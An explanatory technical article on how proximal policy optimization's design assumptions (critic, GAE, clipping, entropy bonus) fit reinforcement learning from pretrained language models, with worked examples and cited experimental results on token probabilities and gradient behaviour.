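# How pretrained language policies change the assumptions behind PPO

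## What problems was PPO designed to solve?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high ones. Researchers at OpenAI published it in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games, where every agent began with random behaviour. Within a few years, developers were also using it to train large language models to give answers that people prefer. Unlike these agents, a language model has already learned from a huge body of text and writes fluently before it receives its first reward. Each part of PPO addresses a difficulty of learning from scratch, and some of those difficulties may shrink or change form when training starts from a pretrained model.

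### States, actions and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state. In an Atari game the state is the recent screen images, the action is a joystick move and the reward is the change in score. The policy, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a state. In modern systems a neural network computes it, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The return is the sum of rewards from step t onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

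Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The goal is a policy with the highest expected return. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average from the same state.

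Policy-gradient methods move θ in the direction that raises the expected return. The textbook derivation, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives in full, is short. The expected return is a sum over all possible episodes (complete runs of the task), each weighted by its probability. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the whole sum is again an average over episodes, and sampling can estimate an average. The logarithm of an episode's probability splits into terms for the starting state, for the environment's responses and for the policy's choices. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the others drop out:

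∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return, E is an average over sampled episodes and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The agent needs no model of how the game or the robot works. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, applies this formula directly. It samples actions, then raises the log-probability of each in proportion to the return that followed.

In a problem with one state and two actions, A and B, a policy with a single parameter θ chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and B with probability 1 − p. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. At θ = 0, both probabilities are 0.5, the gradient of log p is 1 − p = 0.5, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −p = −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, each update changes θ by the reward times the gradient for the sampled action. Sampling A therefore raises θ by 0.5, which lifts the probability of A to about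 0.62, and sampling B leaves θ unchanged. Each action is sampled half the time, so the average step is 0.25.

If we add 10 to both rewards, A is still better by 1 and the average step is still 0.25, but a sample of A moves θ by +5.5 and a sample of B moves it by −5. If the first sample is B, the probability of A drops below 1%. To fix this, we subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from each reward before multiplying by the gradient of the log-probability. With a baseline of 10.5, a sample of A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a sample of B gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, so either sample produces the correct step. A baseline that depends only on the state never changes the average gradient, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero under the policy.

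### Noisy returns: the critic and GAE

A robot that walks for a thousand steps passes through states with very different expected returns, so one number cannot serve as the baseline for all of them. The noise in the gradient estimate also grows with the length of the task. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trace this to credit assignment, because the return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of the actions before and after it.

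The standard answer is a critic, a second network that learns to predict V(s). The policy is then the "actor", and the whole arrangement goes by the name actor-critic. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the observed return gives an estimate of the advantage. The critic can also stand in for part of the return itself. After a single step, the quantity

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

measures how far the agent's prospects rose or fell compared with the prediction. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these one-step differences with weights that fade into the future:

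Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The hat marks an estimate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0 only the first term remains, which has little noise but is unreliable whenever the critic is wrong. At λ = 1 the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus V(sₜ). This estimate is noisy but correct on average, however poor the critic is.

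Consider an episode of three steps with a reward of 1 at the end, no discounting, and critic values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for the three states. The differences between successive values, with the reward as the last value, are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The first action's advantage is 0.1 at λ = 0, 0.5 at λ = 1, and about 0.475 at λ = 0.95, the value that PPO later used. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than noise, because more samples reduce noise, while a biased gradient can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data. They still found some bias worth accepting. With GAE, simulated two-legged and four-legged robots learned to run, and the two-legged tasks required experience equivalent to one to two weeks of real time.

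### Several updates from one batch: the clipped ratio

Collecting that much experience takes a lot of time and computation, and plain REINFORCE discards each batch after one update. Its policy-gradient formula averages over episodes from the current policy. After an update, the stored episodes come from a slightly older policy, called the behaviour policy, so the formula no longer strictly applies to them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, reported that repeated optimization on the same data often causes "destructively large policy updates".

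The first step towards safe reuse is to reweight each sampled action by the probability ratio

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where π_old is the behaviour policy. A ratio of 1.3 means that the action has become 30% more likely since the agent collected the data. Maximizing the average of ρₜ Âₜ, known as the surrogate objective, then takes the place of maximizing the return. The surrogate is only a local stand-in. As *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, its value and gradient match those of the true improvement at the behaviour policy, so it is a first-order approximation. Further away, the new policy would visit other states, about which the old data contain little.

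*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced PPO's predecessor, TRPO. Its theory subtracts from the surrogate a penalty that grows with the distance between the old and new policies. The result is a lower bound on the policy's true performance, and the two are equal at the current policy, so any step that raises the bound cannot make the policy worse. The practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The region inside the limit is the trust region. However, TRPO needs second-order optimization and does not combine well with networks that use dropout or share parameters between the policy and critic.

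PPO aims for similar stability with ordinary gradient steps. Its clipped objective is

L_clip = E[ min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ) ]

The function clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio ρₜ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose an action had probability 0.40 under the behaviour policy and an advantage of +2. Updates then raise its probability to 0.52, so the ratio is 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6, the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and the minimum is 2.4. That value stays the same if the probability rises further, so the gradient for this sample is zero.

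If the same action instead has an advantage of −2 and its probability has fallen to 0.28, a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped term is −1.4 and the clipped term is 0.8 × −2 = −1.6. The minimum is −1.6, which again doesn't change with the ratio, so the gradient no longer lowers the action's probability. Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way, which can happen because all actions share the same network. If the action's probability had risen to 0.52, a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped term would be −2.6 and the clipped term −2.4. The minimum would be the unclipped term, so the gradient would still lower the probability.

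Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after the agent collects a batch, because every ratio equals 1. It can act only once the policy has moved. It removes the incentive to push a ratio further outside the clipping range, but doesn't prevent the ratio from moving there. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, and that an update can step arbitrarily far beyond the range.

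### Premature certainty: the entropy bonus

PPO has no separate search procedure. It discovers better behaviour by sampling from its own policy, so it learns little about actions that the policy rarely samples. If a mediocre action happens to earn a reward early in training, its probability rises, and the alternatives can become so rare that PPO no longer collects the data needed to correct the mistake.

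Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are in a given state:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

For two actions it is 0.69 when both have probability 0.5, and 0.06 when the split is 99 to 1. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added the policy's entropy to the training objective of their Atari agents and found that this improved exploration by discouraging early convergence to a suboptimal, nearly deterministic policy. They credited the technique to work by Williams and Peng from 1991. PPO adopted it as an optional term, which completes the objective:

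L = E[ L_clip − c₁ (V(sₜ) − V_target)² + c₂ H(π) ]

In this formula, L_clip is the term for a single time step, and the squared term trains the critic to predict a target return. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ weight the critic's error and the entropy bonus, respectively.

### The 2017 experiments and the importance of the first policy

The PPO paper reports experiments on three groups of tasks. The first was seven simulated robotics problems in the MuJoCo physics engine, such as making a one-legged hopper move forward, with one million time steps of training each. The second was three tasks in which a 3D humanoid had to run, steer towards moving targets, and get up while being hit by cubes. The third was 49 Atari games. The policy network for the seven robotics problems was tiny by present standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and it output the mean of a bell-shaped distribution over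 motor commands. The width of that distribution was also learned in training, whereas in the humanoid tasks the researchers narrowed it on a fixed schedule so that exploration decreased over time.

On the seven robotics problems, Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, against 0.76 at ε = 0.1 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task, making a "half-cheetah" run, training left the agent far worse than its random start. This is strong evidence for limiting updates under the test's conditions, where training reused data heavily by making ten passes over each batch in small portions.

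The Atari results were more mixed. PPO was simpler than ACER and learned faster, with the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 of the 49 games, compared with 18 for ACER. But when measured by reward at the end of training, ACER did best in 28 games and PPO in 19.

None of these comparisons varied the starting policy, but Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) at Google did in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. The starting policy had a large effect on performance, although publications rarely mention it. Training worked best when the initial action distribution was almost the same in every state, centred on zero force, and fairly narrow. Shrinking the initial weights of the policy network's last layer has roughly this effect, and this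 change alone raised performance on the humanoid task by 66%. An initial standard deviation of 0.5, for actions on a scale from −1 to 1, worked best on every robot but one. The performance score was averaged over all of training, so these gains partly reflect faster learning and not only a better final policy.

In the same study, the plain policy gradient did worse than PPO on all five robots, probably because repeated passes over the data made it stale. Those passes were nevertheless crucial for learning from limited experience. The entropy bonus did not help significantly except on the half-cheetah. Andrychowicz and colleagues conjectured that a carefully chosen starting policy already explores enough to make the bonus redundant. If so, the bonus's value depends on the starting policy. A designer of robot controllers can choose the initial action distribution freely, whereas a language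 model inherits one from pretraining that differs from state to state.

### From robots to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied PPO to text, starting the policy as an exact copy of a pretrained language model. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, the action is the next token, and a rollout is a complete response. A reward model, trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer, scores the finished text. In the usual set-up, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy receives this score at the end of the response and a penalty at every token for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions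 with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then ran PPO on 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts. The reference penalty had a weight of 0.02, and the critic, with 6 billion parameters, started as a copy of the reward model. Even with PPO's clipping, every run of the two smaller models without extra pretraining data diverged once the learning rate exceeded about 8 millionths.

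| Setting | MuJoCo robots (2017) | Atari (2017) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | untrained network | untrained network | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning |
| Data per batch | 2,048 time steps per simulator | 1,024 time steps | 512 responses |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 320 with one simulator | 12 | 8 |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.1, shrinking to 0 | 0.2 |
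| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.99 | no discounting |
| Entropy bonus | none | coefficient 0.01 | none in the stated objective |

InstructGPT kept the clipping range from the robotics experiments but made far less use of each batch. Later methods for language models dropped the critic, and Lambert describes the two most common. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to one prompt and, for each response, uses the average reward of the others as the baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also samples a group of responses, but it subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio.

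The case for PPO's original design comes down to four reasons, each of which depends on the task and on the starting policy:

- Fresh experience is costly enough to justify many updates per batch, so something has to keep the policy close to the one that produced the data.
- Returns are so noisy that a learned critic earns its cost, even though its errors bias the gradient.
- A policy that starts out undecided can become certain too early, which an entropy bonus discourages.
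- Sampling from the policy itself turns up enough rewarded behaviour to learn from.

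## How does a pretrained language model differ from the policy PPO expects?

At the start of reinforcement learning, a language model differs from an untrained robot controller in four ways. It is already competent, it has tens of thousands of possible actions, the token it chooses completely determines the next state, and it usually assigns that token a high probability. These differences affect different parts of PPO, but they tend to occur together, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another.

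### Four separate differences

A pretrained model's strong start helps exploration, because a model that already writes passable answers can earn useful rewards from the first batch. Unlike a random policy, it also has skills that a bad update could destroy. The strength of the start depends on the task. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, tried to train Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics straight after pretraining. It solved about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words, so they first had to fine-tune it on 10,000 correct solutions from a larger model.

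A language model has far more actions to choose from than an Atari agent, whose joystick offers at most 18 moves. Robots are harder to compare, because a motor command can take any value in a range. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents in common robotics benchmarks act in 3 to 6 dimensions for at most about a thousand steps, while reasoning models choose among hundreds of thousands of tokens over several thousand steps. Similar motor commands also have similar effects, so one sample gives some information about nearby commands, whereas tokens with nearby ID numbers need not have similar effects. A large vocabulary is a potential problem for clipping, because the probability ratio covers only the sampled token. It also affects the entropy bonus, since a model can raise its entropy by giving a little probability to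 thousands of useless tokens.

In plain text generation, the next state is always the old text plus the new token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a key distinction from typical reinforcement learning. It matters for the critic, which would otherwise also have to average over events the agent can't control. The contrast is weaker for PPO's own benchmarks, because MuJoCo's simulated physics is deterministic too. Text is unusual in that a trainer can write down the next state without running a simulator, and can go back to any earlier state and continue from there.

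Finally, the policy already has fairly low entropy before PPO training begins, which matters for the entropy bonus. The low entropy may also make the gradient less noisy.

Each difference can occur without the others. A robot controller trained to imitate human demonstrations starts strong, but it has only a few motors, and the physical world doesn't always respond to its actions in the same way. A language model with random weights has the full vocabulary and deterministic transitions, but it writes gibberish and gives every token nearly equal probability. A policy can also be confident in bad actions. So if a part of PPO turns out to be useless for language models, the strong start is only one of several possible reasons.

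### How much probability the top tokens hold

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) measured the confidence of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning on dialogue and before any reinforcement learning. From the second token of a response onwards, the most likely token held about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, held more than 90%. Entropy was highest at the first token, dropped sharply after it, and then stayed low, rising only slightly towards the end.

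These two figures limit the entropy to about 2.7 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The most spread-out distribution that fits them, which reaches this limit, gives 60% to one token and 2% to each of the next 15, and divides the last 10% evenly among the other 31,984. A uniform distribution over all 32,000 tokens has an entropy of ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4 nats.

Suppose a prompt has exactly one rewarded answer, 20 tokens long. A uniform policy over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens produces it with probability (1/32,000)²⁰, about 10⁻⁹⁰. In practice, it will never sample the answer, and if every reward is zero, the policy gradient is zero too. A policy that gives each correct token a probability of 0.6 produces the answer with probability 0.6²⁰, about once in 27,000 tries. If all 256,000 responses in InstructGPT's PPO run had answered this one prompt, about nine would have earned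 the reward. At 0.9 per token, the success rate would be about one in eight.

The example is stricter than most real tasks, which accept many different answers. Even the 0.6 policy produces a particular 200-token answer with a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁴. Pretrained models earn rewards on long tasks because a great many responses count as correct.

### Newer models, base models and reasoning models

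Individual positions vary widely around the 60% average. Wang and colleagues sampled over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, on problems from a mathematics competition. At just over half of the positions, the entropy was below 0.01 nats, which means the next token was practically certain. At a fifth of them, it was above 0.672, close to or higher than the entropy of a coin flip (0.693). *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly reports that, in 45.9 million tokens from three models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. By contrast, as Wang and colleagues note, robot controllers in traditional reinforcement learning typically draw each action from a bell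 curve of preset width, so their entropy is the same at every step.

A policy can look nearly deterministic token by token and still almost never write the same long response twice, because entropy adds up across tokens. If a fifth of the positions have at least 0.672 nats each, a response of 1,000 tokens has at least 134 nats in total, as much as a uniform choice among 10⁵⁸ responses.

Base models, which have had only pretraining, spread probability across many more tokens than fine-tuned models do. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compared the branching factor of Llama models before and after instruction and preference training. The branching factor is e raised to the average entropy per token, so a value of 5 means as much uncertainty as an even choice among five tokens. The study sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability,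 which makes the figures somewhat low. Base models typically had branching factors two to five times those of their fine-tuned versions. In the first few tokens of a response, the difference could be as large as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the fine-tuned one. Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had still lower branching factors, even at equal response lengths.

Most of the narrowing of a model's output distribution can happen before reinforcement learning begins. In one public training pipeline tested on story writing, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and PPO then reduced it only to 2.17. In a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, however, preference fine-tuning narrowed the distribution more than supervised fine-tuning did. Developers who start reinforcement learning from a base model, as is common in research on mathematical reasoning,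 usually begin with a less confident policy than the one Ahmadian and colleagues measured.

Results differ most from the 2024 measurements at the first token. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) measured how much probability instruction-following models gave to their most likely first token on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then forced each model to begin with either its most likely or its 20th most likely token, let it finish normally and checked the answer.

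| Model | Probability of the favourite first token | Correct after the favourite | Correct after the 20th choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.739 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.653 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.773 | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma4-31B-it | 0.995 | 96.7% | 96.6% |

The first token is almost certain in the two 2026 models (the last two rows), whereas it was the least certain token in Ahmadian and colleagues' 2024 measurements. The prompts may explain part of the change, since the 2024 measurements used dialogue rather than mathematics problems.

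The table also shows that a first token's probability can be only loosely related to the accuracy of the answer that follows. Gemma's 20th choice has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, yet it leads to a correct answer just as often as the top choice. The base version has a much flatter first-token distribution, but its ranking is more informative, with accuracy falling from 70% after the top choice to 55% after the 20th. So some of a fine-tuned model's confidence reflects a stylistic preference, and an algorithm that only samples from the policy will rarely test the alternatives.

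### Learning rates and the size of an update

Developers also train language models with much smaller learning rates. The 2017 PPO paper used 3 × 10⁻⁴ for most of its simulated robots. For language models, Ahmadian and colleagues settled on 10⁻⁶ after also trying 10⁻⁵ for PPO, and Wang and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ as well.

| Setting | Learning rate | Gradient steps per batch | Learning rate × steps |
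|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo robots (2017) | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 320 with one simulator | 0.096 |
| Atari (2017) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, shrinking to 0 | 12 | 0.003 at the start |
| Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) | 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0.000002 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | 10⁻⁶ | 16 | 0.000016 |

The last column is a rough limit on how far a single parameter can move during one batch. Adam, the usual optimizer in both fields, rarely changes a parameter by much more than the learning rate in one step. By this measure, the robot controllers' parameters could move thousands of times further per batch than the language models' parameters.

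However, comparing learning rates exaggerates the difference between the policies, because a language model has far more parameters acting together. A network scores each action with a weighted sum of its last hidden layer's outputs. The robot controller has 64 such outputs and the 7-billion-parameter Llama has 4,096. Suppose every output equals 1 and one gradient step moves every weight in the same direction by the full learning rate. The robot's score changes by 64 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.019 and the language model's by 4,096 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.004. In this extreme case, a 300-fold difference in learning rate produces only about a fivefold difference in the score change, even without counting the language model's many other layers, whose weights change at the same time.

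A better comparison would be the change in the action probabilities themselves. In the 2017 robotics experiments, the best version of PPO with a KL penalty used a target KL divergence of 0.01 per update. For one motor with a Gaussian policy of fixed standard deviation, that corresponds to moving the mean by about 14% of the standard deviation. The evidence for language models is less direct. In the runs by Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, which they took as a sign that the policy changes slowly from one batch to the next.

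Low entropy itself explains some of this. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) shows that probability ratios stay close to 1 wherever the behaviour policy was nearly certain. The ratio can't rise far above 1 in these cases, because a token with a probability of 0.99 can't become more than about 1% more likely. This limit applies only to increases, and the token can still become much less likely.

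### The hypothesis to test

Ahmadian and colleagues hypothesize that most of PPO's protections are unnecessary for a policy that starts out strong and concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. The following sections test this hypothesis. Such a policy, they argue, is unlikely to produce very noisy gradients or destructive updates. A critic that reduces noise but adds bias would then do more harm than good, and there would be few destructive updates for clipping to prevent. In their experiments, plain REINFORCE did better than PPO.

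Several earlier studies found that REINFORCE was too noisy for text, where the number of possible actions is huge. Ahmadian and colleagues reply that those studies started from random or weak models. If this explains the failures, the starting policy matters more than the size of the vocabulary, because the earlier models also chose from many tokens and had deterministic transitions. But the argument compares separate studies that differed in other ways. A cleaner test would vary only the starting policy, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did for robots.

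Their own experiments covered models of about 7 billion parameters, with prompts and responses of a few hundred tokens and only two gradient steps per batch. Later work on reasoning uses much longer responses and often more steps, and there is already a serious counterexample to the hypothesis in that setting. In an experiment in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which it could already solve at least some of the time. The experiment was designed to give the model a strong start, and the learning rate was very low. The methods without a trust region still collapsed, as small differences between the text-generation and training software grew.

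## How does a policy gradient behave over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens?

The gradient for a single token has a limited length however many tokens the model chooses from, so a large vocabulary doesn't by itself produce large gradients. When the policy is confident, the gradient is usually very short. But even a confident policy occasionally samples unlikely tokens, which have longer gradients and then account for most of an update.

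### The gradient for one sampled token

The last layer of a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_N into probabilities:

πₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Taking the logarithm gives log πₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If zₖ rises slightly, the first term rises by the same amount. If any logit zⱼ rises slightly, the second term rises πⱼ times as much. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits is therefore

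gₖ = eₖ − π

where π is the vector of all N probabilities and eₖ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the sampled token and a 0 for every other token. REINFORCE multiplies gₖ by the advantage. If the advantage is positive, the update raises the sampled token's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. As Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out, ordinary next-word training has almost the same gradient, with the correct word in place of the sampled one.

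The squared length of this vector is

‖gₖ‖² = (1 − πₖ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ πⱼ² = 1 − 2πₖ + Σⱼ πⱼ²

The policy samples token k with probability πₖ, so the average squared length is

E‖g‖² = 1 − 2 Σₖ πₖ² + Σⱼ πⱼ² = 1 − Σⱼ πⱼ²

*DEEPO* (2026) gives the same proof and calls the result a standard identity. The sum of squared probabilities is always positive, so the average stays below 1 for any vocabulary size.

| Policy over 32,000 tokens | Sum of squared probabilities | Average squared length |
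|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.00003 | 0.99997 |
| 60% on one token, 2% on each of 15 others, the rest spread evenly | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| 99% on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.9801 | 0.0199 |

For a uniform policy over the 18 joystick moves of an Atari game, the average is 0.944. Increasing the number of actions from 18 to 32,000 raises it by only 6%, but putting 99% of the probability on one token cuts it by a factor of 50. The middle row matches the confidence that Ahmadian and colleagues measured in a fine-tuned Llama model, and that level of confidence shortens the gradient only moderately.

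*How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) shows that this average squared length is at most 1 − e^(−H), where H is the entropy in nats. At the near-certain positions that Wang and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, the average is therefore below 0.01, so these positions add very little noise to the gradient.

The identity gives only the gradient with respect to the logits, for one token with an advantage of 1. *What Shared Prefixes Hide* (2026) notes that the change in the model's parameters also depends on how the rest of the network produces the logits. A long response contributes thousands of these vectors, and methods such as GRPO multiply them all by the same noisy reward. Gradients can therefore still be noisy for reasons unrelated to vocabulary size.

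### Large vocabularies and weak starting policies

The early doubts about REINFORCE for text were reasonable, but the problem was that a weak policy rarely finds a reward. Suppose one next token earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The policy samples this token with probability πₖ, so the average gradient with respect to the logits is πₖ(eₖ − π). For a uniform policy over 32,000 tokens, the gradient's length is about 0.00003. If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.6, the length is between 0.24 and 0.34, regardless of how many other tokens there are.

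When Ranzato and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to write headlines, translations and image captions, REINFORCE from scratch did not converge in a reasonable time. They blamed the combination of a random starting policy and a vocabulary of about 10,000 words or more.

Their solution, MIXER, first trained the network on example sentences. This reduced its perplexity, roughly the number of words it chooses between, from about 10,000 to about 50 on one dataset. MIXER then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it to the whole sentence. It outperformed ordinary training on all three tasks and raised the headline-generation score, for example, from 13.0 to 16.2. The vocabulary stayed the same throughout, which supports Ahmadian and colleagues' view that the early failures came from weak starting policies. But MIXER also introduced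 REINFORCE gradually, so the better starting policy may not explain all of the improvement.

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) also suspected that the number of actions was a core cause of instability in pretrained models. They proposed NLPO (natural language policy optimization), a version of PPO that hides unlikely tokens. NLPO keeps a second copy of the policy and updates it only periodically. At each step, this copy selects the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p, normally 0.9, and the policy being trained may sample only from that set.

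In one test, GPT-2, a small pretrained model, had to continue film reviews as positively as possible. PPO reached a sentiment score of 0.602 and NLPO 0.611, with almost identical fluency. Stricter masks lowered NLPO's score to 0.588 at p = 0.5 and 0.579 at p = 0.1. If the number of actions were the main obstacle, removing most of the vocabulary should have helped much more.

Ramamurthy and colleagues found that NLPO generally did better than PPO across their seven tasks, especially after supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this mainly to the mask acting as an extra constraint, since it ties the policy to a recent version of itself. In that case, the mask works more like a trust region than a solution to the problem of large vocabularies.

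### Why rare tokens dominate an update

When a policy gives 99% of its probability to one token and samples that token, the gradient has a length of 0.01. When it samples any other token, the length is about 1.41. The other tokens make up only 1% of samples on average but contribute 99.5% of the average squared length.

The large steps are correct. If every token had the same advantage, 99 small steps for the most likely token would exactly cancel one large step for a rare token, so the policy would stay where it was on average. In a real batch, though, the rare token may appear in a response with an unusually high or low reward, and the small steps then no longer cancel its large one.

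Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, gave limits on this effect. At the logits, for a sampled token with probability π and advantage A,

|A| √(N/(N − 1)) (1 − π) ≤ ‖gradient‖ ≤ |A| √2 (1 − π)

For a large vocabulary, the first square root is almost exactly 1. With equal advantages, the gradient for a token with probability 0.01 is therefore at least 70 times as long as the gradient for a token with probability 0.99.

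Yang and colleagues extend both limits to the network's earlier layers by assuming that no layer can cancel a gradient. Real output layers don't fully satisfy this assumption. For example, the output layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits, so some combinations of logit gradients cancel during backpropagation. Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by measuring the gradient over all of a model's parameters, which was roughly proportional to 1 − π.

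They then tested whether these gradients determine the update, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that GRPO was training on logic puzzles. They divided the sampled tokens into four groups by probability. An update using only tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of all tokens in nearly the same pattern as the full update. An update using only tokens above 0.75 produced a very different pattern. High-probability tokens even changed more in probability when the update excluded them than when it used only them, because all tokens share the same parameters.

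As a result, the probabilities of many high-probability tokens move in the opposite direction to their advantages. Among tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely. The test used plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 10⁻³, whereas the actual training used Adam at 10⁻⁶, so the exact proportions may differ in training.

Yang and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, advantage reweighting, multiplies each advantage by απ + (1 − α), where α is a constant. At α = 0.3, the rarest tokens keep about 70% of their weight and near-certain tokens keep nearly all of it. The correction is mild. In the 99% example, it reduces a rare token's gradient from about 141 times the length of the favourite's to about 99 times.

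The second remedy, Lopti (low-probability token isolation), updates the model on tokens with probabilities up to 0.5 first, then on the remaining tokens. If the first stage wrongly lowers the probability of a high-probability token, that token's gradient grows and the second stage can correct it. When the order was reversed, training did worse than with plain GRPO and eventually collapsed. Lopti takes more computation because it updates the model twice.

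In these puzzles, each islander either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out which. On a 3-billion-parameter model, reweighting improved accuracy over plain GRPO by 35.9%, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. The advantage was small for puzzles with few characters and large for the hardest ones.

Gains on mathematics were much smaller. On one training set, average accuracy rose from 39.0% to 40.0% with reweighting and to 39.6% with Lopti. On another, it rose from 39.8% to 41.1% with reweighting and to 40.7% with Lopti. Combining the methods brought no further improvement. All experiments used the same random seed, so differences of about one point could partly be due to chance.

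Removing high-probability tokens from the update made GRPO considerably worse on the puzzles, so these results don't mean that training should ignore such tokens. This finding seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' advice to train only on the highest-entropy positions, where sampled tokens also tend to have low probabilities.

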